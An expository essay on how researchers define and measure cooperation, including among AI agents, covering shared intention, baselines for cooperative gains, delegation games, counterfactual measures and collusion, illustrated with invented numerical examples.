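Dafoe and colleagues define a cooperation problem by what agents could gain together, regardless of why they act. Biologists who follow West and colleagues also need to know why a behaviour persists. Researchers using either approach would classify most standard examples the same way, but they would differ on behaviour that benefits others when that benefit does not help explain the behaviour.

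In an invented case, a firm's delivery robot carries a blade in winter to get through snow on the pavement, and it leaves a clear path behind it. On a snowy morning, the firm gains 4 from its deliveries and the residents gain 6 from being able to walk to the shops. Both would have gained 0 if the robot had stayed in its depot.

Both parties gain and joint welfare rises by 10, so anyone who judges by results would call this a success. It fits Dafoe and colleagues' footnote about mutually beneficial actions, although it is not a cooperation problem in their sense, because there was no obstacle to the gain. West and colleagues' definition excludes it because the robot would plough its way along the street even if the street were empty. The residents' path is a by-product, like the dung that feeds the beetle.

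A council that wants to know how much the street gained from the robots' ploughing last winter needs only the results. If it is thinking of selling its own snowplough, it also needs to know why the robots ploughed. They did it to clear their own way, so the residents will lose the path if the firm buys robots with wide tracks that can drive over the snow, as it may next year. If the robots had ploughed to help the residents, the firm would have had a reason to keep the blades.

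### Acting together on purpose

Some philosophers set a stronger condition than the biologists do, requiring the participants to intend to act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses John Searle's example of people who run to a shelter, either separately or as a group. Their movements could be identical in both cases, and only their intentions differ.

The best-known account is Michael Bratman's *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features:

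- mutual responsiveness, meaning that each participant adjusts to what the other does and intends;
- commitment to the joint activity, meaning that each intends that they do it together;
- commitment to mutual support, meaning that each will help the other to do their part, at least in some circumstances.

Bratman's usual example is two people painting a house. Each must intend that they paint it together, and their more detailed plans must mesh, meaning that both can be carried out. A plan to paint the whole house red doesn't mesh with a plan to paint it blue. Both people must also know that they share these intentions, and each must want the other's intention to help bring about the painting. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, explains that this last requirement excludes brute force. If one person handcuffs another to a broken oven door to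 keep it shut, they are not cooking dinner cooperatively, even if both want dinner.

The robot and the residents have no such intentions. It would not be enough, either, if the residents learned the robot's timetable and left home just after it passed. In *What Is Minimally Cooperative Behavior?* (2020), Ludwig argues that taking advantage of what one expects another to do is not cooperation, even when each side responds to the other.

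The psychologist Michael Tomasello adapted Bratman's account to explain how human cooperation evolved. *Minimal Cooperation (Editorial Introduction)* (Fiebich, 2020) describes his view that partners in a small group share a goal, act because the others share it, and all know this. Protevi quotes him as adding underlying "cooperative motives to help and to share with others". Psychologists call this ability to think and act as a "we" shared intentionality. The entry *Shared Intentionality* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts it with the "cooperative interactions of other animal species". On that usage, chimpanzees can cooperate without shared intentionality, so it need not define all cooperation.

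These conditions may be too demanding even for some humans. Blomberg notes that Bratman's account requires intentions about other people's intentions, which young children seem to lack although they appear to do things together. Fiebich reports that Glenda Satne and Alessandro Salice object to Tomasello's account because it leaves out infants who help others before they can talk. Ludwig, whose account is less demanding, is willing to call the earliest cases a kind of "proto-social" cooperation.

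Paternotte (2014), in *Minimal Cooperation*, points out that most definitions of cooperation give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. An interaction that fails Bratman's test may therefore still be cooperation.

### Cooperation without a shared intention

In *Cooperation*, the philosopher Salomone-Sehr argues that shared intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. An assembly-line worker can cooperate with colleagues without caring about the firm's profits or knowing how the parts fit together. The workers cooperate if their activities interlock to serve a common purpose, even if only their supervisor has that purpose. Salomone-Sehr compares the worker to a driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine but still serves road safety.

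Salomone-Sehr's other condition is that no participant undermines another's agency, for example by coercion or exploitation. He denies that prisoners of war cooperate with captors who force them to help build a bridge, even if both groups intend to build it together. He says the same of exploited workers who are better off than the unemployed. Economists who define cooperation as a joint gain would have to count those workers as cooperating.

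Ludwig disagrees on both points. He thinks that every case of cooperation involves a shared intention and that people can cooperate under threat. Unlike Ludwig, Salomone-Sehr counts commuters who steer around each other in a crowded station as cooperating, because together they avoid collisions. Bratman (2008) treats a similar case, walking alongside a stranger, as coordination that falls short of acting together.

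Salomone-Sehr also denies that cooperation requires a willingness to help. Two rivals in a singing contest may have to perform a duet in unison while the judges mark them individually. They cooperate in singing the duet even though neither wants to help the other.

The table applies the conditions to insects, firms and trained programs. Ludwig says that insects lack the relevant intentions, and calls biologists' use of "cooperation" for them "linguistic exaptation", meaning that an existing word is given a new use. Most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions, not claims that these writers make.

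| Condition | Insects | Firms | Trained programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to the other (Bratman) | In behaviour only | Yes, through their staff | In behaviour, at least |
| Each intends the joint activity (Bratman) | No | Yes, if a firm can have intentions | Perhaps, if a plan that guides behaviour is an intention |
| Each is committed to helping (Bratman) | They help, but without a commitment | Yes, by contract or policy | They can learn to help, but commitment is as uncertain as intention |
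| All know that they share a goal (Tomasello) | No | Perhaps, through their managers | Perhaps, if they can model what others know |
| Activities serve a common purpose (Salomone-Sehr) | Yes, if a biological function is a purpose | Yes | Yes, since the purpose can be the designer's |
| Nobody's agency is undermined (Salomone-Sehr) | Unclear whether they have agency | Yes, unless one coerces or exploits another | Unclear whether they have agency |

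The entry on firms' intentions relies on an argument by Christian List and Philip Pettit, which Salomone-Sehr describes. A hiring committee that votes on each criterion separately may choose a candidate whom no member would have chosen, so the decision seems to belong to the committee.

Programs vary more than the table shows. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* reports that some researchers build collaborative systems out of individual intentions alone, much as Bratman does. If a program stores an explicit plan and a record of its partner's plan, an engineer can read both and check whether they mesh. Researchers usually have to infer a trained neural network's plan from its behaviour or from indirect evidence about its internal workings.

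### Reward, design and the agent's own goal

West and colleagues wrote about organisms, so applying their definition to a trained agent requires a substitute for the phrase "selected for because of its beneficial effect". The substitute could refer to at least three things: the reward that shaped the behaviour in training, the designer's aim, or the agent's own goal. These can conflict, as another invented version of the delivery robot shows.

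A delivery robot can drive on the road or plough its way along the pavement. In training it earns 10 points for each parcel and loses 1 for each minute. The road takes 6 minutes and the pavement takes 8, so the robot would earn 4 points by road and 2 by pavement. But the engineers also add residents' ratings to the reward, and these are 3 points higher when the robot leaves a clear path. The robot then earns 5 points on the pavement and still earns 4 on the road, so it learns to plough.

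The engineers added the ratings because complaints about blocked doorways were costing the firm money, and none of them had thought about snow. After training the robot, the firm tests it on a street of empty houses. It ploughs the pavement there too, although taking the road would be quicker, which suggests that it learned to plough wherever there is snow, whether or not anyone benefits.

| Substitute for selection | What explains the ploughing | Verdict |
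|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The residents gave higher ratings for a clear path | The robot cooperates with the residents |
| Designer's aim | The engineers wanted to save the firm money | The robot serves the firm, and the path is a by-product |
| Robot's own goal | The robot ploughs any snowy pavement | The ploughing is not for anyone's benefit |

The training reward most closely matches West and colleagues' definition because training, like natural selection, retains behaviours for their effects. However, the match holds only to the extent that ratings reflect benefits. If the robot could earn the same 3 points by playing a tune, training would favour the tune, even though the residents' snow would not be cleared.

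West and colleagues consider the selection that maintains a behaviour now, but many developers stop training a model before they release it. If the firm would replace a robot whose ratings fell, that could count as continuing selection. Otherwise, the ploughing is the result of a process that has ended.

The designer's aim fits better with Salomone-Sehr's idea that a purpose can lie outside the agent. A weakness of using this aim is that the verdict depends on how broadly one describes it. The snow is part of "keeping the residents content" but not of "avoiding complaints about doorways." A large design team may also have no single aim.

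Bratman's conditions concern the agent's own goal, which is the best guide to what the robot will do on an unfamiliar street but the hardest of the three to establish. The robot might plough the empty street because it can't tell that the houses are empty. Similarly, a language model that picks the cooperative move without any strategy may have no goal of helping, even if its developers rewarded helpfulness throughout training.

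### Whether cooperation must be costly

Suppose that a robot belonging to one firm frees a rival firm's robot from a snowdrift. The delay costs the first firm 1 and saves the second firm 4. A month later, the second firm's robot returns the favour, which is worth 3 to the first firm. (This case is also invented.)

Experimenters who measure costly contributions count an act as cooperation only if the actor gives something up. Biologists who reserve "cooperation" for mutual benefit exclude acts that leave the actor worse off overall. West and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on whether the actor gains or loses. The table shows how each definition would classify the first robot's help, assuming the robot helps partly because doing so benefits its rival.

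| Period counted | Helper's net payoff | Sacrifice required | Net loss forbidden | Cost ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day of the rescue | −1 | Cooperation | Not cooperation | Cooperation |
| The whole month | −1 + 3 = +2 | Not cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

The act is the same in both rows. The name "reciprocal altruism" is misleading for the same reason. West and colleagues attribute some of the confusion about human altruism to researchers who seem to measure only short-term costs.

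Even over a fixed period, the helper's payoff is uncertain. If the rival returns the favour with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one third. At p = 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.5, but half of all helpers end up with −1. A definition that excludes acts with a net loss must therefore specify whether the loss is expected or actual.

The designers of artificial agents often choose the period. If a learning algorithm's discount factor is 0.9 per week, a return of 3 after ten weeks is worth about 1.05 at the time of the rescue, slightly more than the cost. The same return after eleven weeks is worth about 0.94, so helping is a loss. If a training run ends before the favour is returned, the robot never receives the return and so can't have learned to help because of it.

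A sacrifice is better treated as evidence of the reason for an act than as part of the definition of cooperation. The cost of contributing in a public goods game rules out selfishness only over the period that the experimenters measure, and it does not rule out other explanations, such as confusion or habit. Researchers who can test the reason directly have less need to require a sacrifice.

### Tests that could settle a case

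As with the bacteria that feed on each other's waste, the most direct test is to remove the recipient's benefit and see whether the behaviour persists. The council could heat the pavement so that the snow melts soon after the robot trained on ratings passes. The residents would then get a clear path and give the extra 3 points whichever route the robot takes, so the road would earn 7 and the pavement 5. If training continues and the robot switches to the road, the benefit to the residents was maintaining the ploughing. If it still ploughs after long training, something else probably explains it.

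This test works only if training continues, because a robot that no longer learns would go on ploughing out of habit, whatever had originally favoured the behaviour. Testing the robot's own goal would instead require stopping its training and giving it clear information that nobody will benefit. The empty street would be better evidence if the engineers had first confirmed that the robot can tell occupied houses from empty ones. Establishing the designer's aim would require interviewing the engineers or reading their plans.

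Testing why the robot helps takes two separate changes, because the rescue both benefits the rival and earns a return favour. Suppose first that another machine always frees the stuck robot a moment later, so the rescue makes no difference to the rival and earns no favour. If the helper gradually stops, the benefit to the rival was part of the reason for helping, which meets West and colleagues' condition. This doesn't show whether the help was altruistic. To test that, researchers would let the rescue work but prevent any return favour. If the helper then stops, its help depended on the favour. Help that continues must have another source, such as a reward that the two robots share.

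Researchers can run such tests more easily on programs than on animals, since they can copy an agent and retrain each copy under different conditions. They would need several copies for each condition, because chance affects what an agent learns. Repeating the training of the largest language models would be very expensive, so researchers may have to use smaller models or make changes only late in training. These methods give weaker evidence about how the original behaviour arose.

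## Which baseline a cooperative gain is measured from

Parties can be better off only relative to some other outcome, but definitions of cooperation based on joint gains rarely specify that outcome. The meaning that Dafoe and colleagues suggest in a footnote requires only that the parties could have ended up worse off, which is nearly always true.

### Paying a robber

Suppose that a robber stops a traveller on an empty road and threatens to attack unless the traveller hands over some money. The payoffs are as follows:

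| Outcome | Traveller | Robber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The traveller refuses and the robber attacks | −100 | −10 | −110 |
| The traveller pays | −20 | 20 | 0 |

Paying leaves the traveller 80 better off and the robber 30 better off than the attack would, so it is a Pareto improvement over the attack. Compared with never meeting, the traveller loses 20, the robber gains 20 and the total is unchanged. The payment fits the footnote's description of cooperation if the attack is the baseline.

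Dafoe and colleagues clearly don't intend this result, since they list coercion and exclusion among the potential downsides of cooperative capabilities. They warn that some of these capabilities are closely related to coercive ones, and that learning to cooperate can be hard to separate from learning to coerce and compete. The table suggests one way to distinguish cooperation from coercion. An ordinary trader offers something that leaves the other party better off than if they had never met. The robber first threatens the traveller with a much worse outcome, then charges for not bringing it about.

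*Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (Clifton and Martin, 2022) points out that the ability to commit to peaceful agreements can also facilitate coercive commitments. The robber loses 10 by attacking, so a self-interested robber whose demand has failed would rather walk away. A traveller who knows this can safely refuse, unless the robber can commit to attacking. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists credible commitment among the abilities that machine intelligence may change. It also warns that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. In the robbery, bargaining fails if the traveller refuses a robber who is committed to attacking, and the two then lose 110 between them.

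Comparing every outcome with never meeting identifies the robber's threat, but it doesn't show whether a price is fair. Suppose a swimmer is drowning, which would be a loss of 100, and a passing captain offers a rescue for 60. The effort of the rescue is a loss of 2 to the captain. The swimmer ends up with −60 instead of −100, and the captain with 58 instead of 0. Both are better off than if they had never met, as in an ordinary sale, but many people would say the captain exploited the swimmer. A fee of 5 would also have left both of them better off.

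Sometimes the parties cannot avoid each other. A farmer who diverts water from a stream might offer to stop if the farmer downstream pays £1,000 a year. Whether this is a sale or a ransom depends on whether the upstream farmer was entitled to the water. A payoff table doesn't show who was entitled to it, so the baseline has to come from law or a moral judgement.

### Threats that support cooperation

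The threat of punishment often sustains cooperation, so coercion can't simply mean getting one's way by threats. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiment, group members could pay to reduce a free-rider's income. Like the robber, they accepted a loss to harm someone who didn't do what they wanted.

Consider a member who contributes all 20 tokens only for fear of punishment, in a group where everyone else contributes too. This member earns 32. The comparison looks different from each of three baselines:

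| Baseline | Member's income at the baseline | Change from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | +12 |
| The member free-rides and each of the others assigns one punishment point | 30.8 | +1.2 |
| The member free-rides without punishment | 44 | −12 |

The first row gives a reason to treat this as cooperation. The reluctant contributor does better than if the group had no working project, whereas the traveller does worse than if there had been no robber. Even a punished free-rider, with 30.8 tokens, is better off than someone in a group where nobody contributes. The reluctant contributor might still feel coerced, as the third row shows, because someone who regards free-riding on willing contributors as normal will see the threat of punishment as a loss.

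The severity of the punishment also matters. If each of the three contributors assigned two points instead of one, the free-rider would lose 60% of 44 tokens and keep 17.6, less than the 20 that everyone has when no one contributes. The trigger strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is milder. Its punishment is a return to mutual defection, which gives each player 1, and a player can always get at least that much by defecting.

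### Distance from the best joint outcome

One way to avoid choosing among these baselines is to measure the shortfall from the best possible result. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses welfare regret, the highest joint welfare that a set of players could reach minus the joint welfare they do reach, where joint welfare is the average of the players' payoffs.

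They illustrate the idea elsewhere with two groups of prehistoric hunter-gatherers who share all their food:

| Choices | Joint score | Welfare regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups gather fruit | 2 | 8 |
| One group hunts a mammoth and the other gathers | 1 | 9 |
| Both groups hunt the mammoth | 10 | 0 |

The two groups want exactly the same thing, but they can still get stuck gathering. If both are gathering, a group that switches to hunting on its own lowers the score from 2 to 1. If p is the probability that the other group hunts, hunting gives an average score of 1 + 9p and gathering gives 2 − p, so hunting is better only when p is above 10%. Two groups that have always gathered might each estimate that p is below 10%.

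To calculate welfare regret, we find the best combination of moves as if a single controller could choose for everyone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that treating the players as one decision-maker preserves the best attainable value in games where all players receive the same payoff and can observe the whole situation. But the proof doesn't show that players who choose separately will reach that value, as the hunter-gatherers illustrate.

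Welfare regret has two weaknesses as a measure of cooperation. First, it ignores who gets what. In the robbery, the highest total payoff is 0, which the pair reaches if they never meet or if the victim pays the robber. Paying the robber therefore has a welfare regret of zero.

The size of a cooperative gain doesn't show how the players achieved it. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) criticise research on teams of humans and AI agents for measuring only task reward. Two cooks might earn a high reward by delivering plenty of soup because one works around the other. Biswas and colleagues propose measuring "constructive interdependence" instead, which is how much the partners rely on each other's actions to achieve the shared goal.

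### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues developed their measures for delegation games, in which several people, the principals, each delegate to a machine, the agent. Only the agents act, but the principals' payoffs determine how good the outcome is. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals.

In their first example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, but loses 3 or 2 respectively if both choose the same route and cause congestion. The cars' payoffs are:

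| | Second car takes motorway | Second car takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3. If they took different routes, they would average 4, so the welfare regret is 1. However, the car that moved to the beachfront would drop from 3 to 2. On a single journey, welfare regret can therefore be positive even when no other outcome would benefit both cars. If they made the journey many times and took turns on the motorway, each would average 4 and both would gain.

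Sourbut and colleagues also define an ideal welfare, which is the average payoff if each player could have its favourite outcome at the same time. In this game it is 6. The cars can't reach it because they can't both drive alone on the motorway. The gap between 4 and 6 comes from their conflicting preferences, so better coordination wouldn't remove it.

Delegation can fail through a problem of control, in which an agent does not act as its principal would like, or a problem of cooperation, in which the agents fail to work well together. Each can arise from differing preferences or from a lack of ability, which gives four measures:

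| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to the best payoff available to it, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another's |
| Collective capability | How far the agents avoid the losses that self-interested choices would cause |

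Individual alignment runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Before comparing two sets of payoffs, Sourbut and colleagues shift and rescale each, because utility has no natural unit or zero point.

Collective capability returns to a lower baseline, the worst Nash equilibrium, and measures how much of the distance from there to the best outcome the agents cover. If both cars are individually rational, they score 0 for taking the motorway together and 1 for splitting up. Sourbut and colleagues adapted this measure from the price of anarchy, a standard comparison between the best outcome and the worst equilibrium. If the agents make individual mistakes, the baseline is the worst outcome that agents who err to that extent could settle on.

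We can also measure the conflict in a game by how much of their rewards the players would have to exchange to align individual and collective interests. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates the smallest such exchange in three simulated environments involving shared resources or public goods. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player would have to give the other at least 40% of its reward. A player who defects against a cooperator would then keep 60% of 5, which is 3, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation.

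### Why alignment needs calibration

Sourbut and colleagues proved that when agents cooperate perfectly and are perfectly aligned with their principals, no Pareto improvement among the principals is possible. They had expected the outcome to also be the best joint outcome for the principals, but could not prove this.

Suppose the two hunter-gatherer groups send robots to hunt for them, and there are two valleys to hunt in. (The numbers are invented.) The second robot has the same preferences as its group, but its designer wrote its utilities on a scale three times as large.

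| | Groups' payoffs | Groups' average | Robots' payoffs | Robots' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valley | 12, 8 | 10 | 12, 24 | 18 |
| Second valley | 7, 11 | 9 | 7, 33 | 20 |

Each robot ranks the valleys as its own group does, so both are perfectly aligned. They also cooperate perfectly, choosing the second valley because it has the higher average for the two robots. But the groups average only 9 there, and would have averaged 10 in the first valley. The robots have in effect given the second group's preferences three times as much weight.

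Calibration means that the ratio between the strength of a principal's preferences and its agent's is the same for every pair. If each robot's utilities were three times its group's, the robots would choose the first valley. Calibration is a matter of fairness as well as engineering because it determines how much each party counts in a compromise. Both valleys are far better for everyone than gathering fruit, so we can't use a baseline of no cooperation to decide which compromise to choose.

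Calibration doesn't matter when all the agents have identical preferences. But people delegating to machines usually want different things, so agents perfectly aligned with them will have different preferences too.

### The theorem and the simulations

The main theorem puts an upper limit on how much joint welfare the principals can lose. In simplified notation:

principals' regret ≤ A + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − C)(w* − w₀)] + R

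A is zero if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal, and grows with misalignment. The terms in square brackets concern the agents' own welfare. Here w* is the best welfare they can attain, w₀ is their welfare in the worst equilibrium, and wₑ is the worst level they could settle at given their individual mistakes. C is the agents' collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' scale into the principals', and R is a remainder that is zero if the agents are properly calibrated or have identical preferences.

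We can apply the theorem to two firms whose agents are rational and perfectly aligned, and who play the Prisoner's Dilemma on the firms' own scale of payoffs. A and R are then zero and r is 1. The worst equilibrium gives an average of 1 and the best outcome an average of 3. The agents make no individual mistakes, so wₑ is also 1. If their collective capability is 0, the limit on the loss is (1 − 0)(3 − 1) = 2. They defect and average 1, which is 2 below the best, so the loss equals the limit.

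Sourbut and colleagues also prove that perfect control does not guarantee high welfare. They construct games in which every agent is aligned and rational, but welfare in the only equilibrium is near the bottom of the possible range. Small errors by individual agents can also compound into large welfare losses when several agents interact, although in many games the players' welfare is much less sensitive to mistakes.

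To illustrate the theorem, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one of the four measures at a time, held the others at 0.9, and averaged over 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating when there are few outcomes. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, though the theorem's limits became looser. Since the games were random and the measures were built into them, the simulations test the mathematics, not how real AI agents behave.

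Outside a simulation, researchers would have to estimate the measures from what they observe. When Sourbut and colleagues tried this with samples from 100 random games of various sizes, they found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. To judge how well agents are cooperating, a researcher needs to know what better and worse outcomes were available, and agents with fixed abilities may never produce those outcomes. Seeing the agents act both alone and together also helps. If payoffs can't be negative and researchers have observed the agents together often enough, dividing the lowest joint welfare by the highest gives an upper limit on collective capability. Agents that have averaged as little as 3 and as much as 12 could therefore score at most 0.25.

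### Comparison with a self-interested actor

Welfare regret describes a group's result, so it doesn't show which member was responsible. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) instead compares the effects of one agent's actions with the effects a self-interested actor would have had in a similar position. The comparison holds the other agents' behaviour fixed and specifies how far ahead, and over what area, to count the effects.

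The comparison requires predicting what the self-interested actor would do, which is difficult in a game with several players. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) explains that such a game has no single best policy, because each player's best response depends on the others' policies. Once the other players' policies are fixed, those players become part of the environment, and the game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent making a series of decisions.

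With two agents, the reduction works as follows. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the other agent takes action b in state s. The probability that the actor's own action a leads from state s to state s′ is then

P(s′ | s, a) = the sum over b of π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b).

The actor's expected reward is the same kind of average. A standard planning algorithm can find the selfish policy, which is the one that earns the actor the most. In its simplest form, the measure is the group's welfare under the actor's real behaviour minus the group's welfare under the selfish policy.

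A robot can free a rival firm's robot from a snowdrift, at a cost of 1 to its own firm and a benefit of 4 to the other. Over a single day, a self-interested robot would drive past, so the rescue adds 4 − 1 = 3 to the pair's welfare relative to that baseline and counts as cooperative. Over a month, the rival will return a favour worth 3, so a self-interested robot would also stop to help, and the difference is zero. If the rival never returns favours, the rescue scores 3 over the month as well. The score therefore depends on the time period and the partner, even though the robot does the same thing in each case.

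Paying a robber who is certain to attack also scores zero, because a self-interested traveller would pay too. Under this comparison, giving in to a threat does not count as cooperation, whereas welfare regret is the same for giving in as for a peaceful journey.

Barnett and colleagues complain that researchers often take an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach to cooperative behaviour, and that existing formal definitions lead to category errors, conceptual confusions and mistaken conclusions. Calling two cooks in Overcooked cooperative because they share a reward, for example, would be a category error, since the shared reward is part of their task and not their behaviour. In Gathering, where agents collect apples and can fire at each other, an observer could mistakenly conclude that an agent is considerate because it never fires. If apples are so plentiful that firing would waste time,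 a self-interested agent would not fire either, so the counterfactual score is zero.

They applied the measure to varied behaviours in mixed-motive social dilemmas and multi-step predator–prey games, all taken from earlier multi-agent research. They conclude that the results show the importance of defining cooperation clearly, and recommend the measure to developers who want to check whether a system behaves cooperatively. They say it is simple to compute because it requires solving only a problem with one decision-maker. That is true when researchers know the rules of the game and the other agents' policies, as they do in a simulation. A researcher studying drivers or negotiators would first have to estimate both.

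The idea also matches how people judge one another. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue that whether someone helped depends on both their intention and the difference their action made. To judge that difference, people have to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Barnett and colleagues' comparison covers the difference an action made but not the intention behind it, so an agent can get a high score by accident.

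An incompetent agent could score as cooperative by accident. When apples are scarce in Gathering, a capable self-interested agent would fire at its rival. An agent that leaves the rival alone because it never learned to aim would score well, since its behaviour benefits the rival more than the selfish policy would. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the agent with a self-interested one of similar ability, but they would have to decide what counts as similar.

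### Measuring cooperative intelligence

Both measures concern behaviour in a particular game, but an agent's cooperative intelligence should be more general. Clifton and Martin presented early work on defining and measuring it at a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar in March 2022. They argued that without a rigorous measure, the Foundation could not know whether it was achieving its aim of differential progress, which means advancing cooperative skills more than dual-use ones.

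One game isn't enough to judge whether a technology raises welfare. Suppose a new technology allows agents to make binding commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a conditional promise to cooperate could raise the players' total from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. In the robbery, the same technology makes the threat to attack believable. If one traveller in ten refuses anyway, the average total falls from 0 to −11. If payoffs in the two games are in the same unit, the technology raises average welfare only when more than about 73% of encounters are like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The travellers who pay don't affect this figure, because their losses equal the robbers' gains. Giving extra weight to victims' losses would raise it.

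A score for cooperative intelligence requires assumptions about which situations agents will meet and how often. It also requires a baseline, which here is the welfare agents would achieve without the new ability. A researcher who instead compared paying with having the threat carried out would find that being able to commit to the threat had benefited the travellers as well.

### Both measures in one Prisoner's Dilemma

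The table shows welfare regret and the simple version of the counterfactual measure for a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both measures use the total of the two players' payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues use averages, which would halve the regret figures. A self-interested Row would always defect, so Row's counterfactual score is the actual total minus the total if Row had defected and Column had made the same move.

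| Row, Column | Payoffs | Welfare regret | Row's counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Which case is the most cooperative depends on the measure. Regret is lowest when both players cooperate, but Row's score is highest when Row cooperates with a defector, because Row's choice then makes the largest difference to the total. Regret is much higher when both players defect than when only Row does, whereas Row's score is zero in both cases. Regret is 1 when either player defects alone, so it doesn't show which player exploited the other.

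These results depend on using the total payoff. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 7 instead of 5, the highest total is 7 and mutual cooperation has a regret of 1. Row's score for cooperating with a cooperator becomes 6 − 7 = −1. Someone who objects to giving cooperation a negative score could count only the effect on Column, which is still +3, but that measure would ignore the payoff Row gives up by cooperating.

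Sourbut and colleagues mention a third view, on which the game already includes every means of cooperating that the players have. On this view, defecting in a true Prisoner's Dilemma is trivially the cooperative action, because it is the only thing to do. Players with better cooperative abilities would not have been in that game. Sourbut and colleagues reject this approach for their own measures because it mixes up the players' ability to cooperate with the conflict between their preferences.

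Repetition separates the two measures further. Suppose that the original game continues indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.8, and that both players cooperate in every round. The total is worth 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30, the most they can achieve, so regret is zero. Row's counterfactual score depends on Column's policy:

| Column's policy | What a self-interested Row would do | Row's score for always cooperating |
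|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until Row defects, then defect forever | Cooperate | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Cooperate whatever Row does | Defect | 30 − 25 = 5 |

An observer would see the same moves in both cases. To calculate Row's score, a researcher has to know how Column would have responded to a defection, which a record of unbroken cooperation doesn't show. With artificial agents, the researcher could copy Column, have Row defect against the copy once, and see how the copy responds.

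## Collusion and the people outside the agreement

Welfare regret and the counterfactual measure both count only the payoffs of the players in a game. If the players are sellers who have agreed not to compete, they can score well on either measure even when their customers lose more than the sellers gain.

### A market with two sellers

Suppose two firms sell identical spring water that costs them nothing to produce. Each firm chooses how many units to sell, and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is the total. Economists call this Cournot competition. If the firms sell q₁ and q₂ units, the first earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂) / 2. Likewise, the second earns the most when q₂ = (12 − q₁) / 2. Both conditions hold only when each firm sells 4 units. In this Nash equilibrium, the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

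The buyers gain too, because most of them would have paid more than 4. Each buyer's surplus is the most they would have paid minus the price. It falls steadily from 8 for the keenest buyer to 0 for the last one, so the total is 8 × 8 / 2 = 32.

If the firms form a cartel, they choose Q to maximise their joint earnings, Q(12 − Q), which peak at 36 when Q is 6. Each firm then supplies 3 units.

| | Separate sellers | Cartel | Change |
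|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Units sold | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Sellers' earnings | 16 + 16 = 32 | 18 + 18 = 36 | +4 |
| Buyers' surplus | 32 | 18 | −14 |
| Total | 64 | 54 | −10 |

The buyers pay 2 more for each of the six units, which moves 12 from them to the sellers. They also lose 2 of surplus on the two units they no longer buy. The sellers lose the 8 they used to earn on those two units, so they gain only 4 overall.

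If each firm can bring either 3 or 4 units, the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means restricting supply to 3. They earn 18 each if both cooperate and 16 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 15 and the other earns 20.

Most of the definitions in use would count the cartel as cooperation. West and colleagues' definition concerns organisms, but its two conditions can be applied to firms. A firm that brings 3 units when its rival brings 4 gives up 1 in earnings and adds 4 to the rival's, so its restraint benefits the rival. If each firm holds back partly because the other does so in return, the restraint also persists because of that benefit. The definition sets no condition on effects on third parties. An experimenter who looks for costly contributions would also find one, at least within a single period.

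Game theorists define the firms' game as cooperative only if a court would enforce the cartel's contract. Where the law forbids cartels, the firms have to rely on threats to resume competing if one of them breaks the agreement.

The cartel is also a joint gain for the sellers, and their welfare regret is zero because 36 is the most they can earn. It fails only when the buyers are counted. The sellers gain 4 and the buyers lose 14, so the cartel is not a Pareto improvement and it lowers the total. It also fails the Kaldor-Hicks test, since the sellers' gain is too small to compensate the buyers.

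### How AI researchers classify collusion

Dafoe and colleagues list collusion among the ways cooperative competence can harm people outside the cooperating group. For example, criminals use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web to trade with one another, and bidders in an auction can agree to fix prices. They add that productive societies forbid students from sharing exam answers and peer reviewers from asking authors for payment. They put "cooperation" in quotation marks when discussing such cases, although two students who share answers may both get better grades, which is a joint gain.

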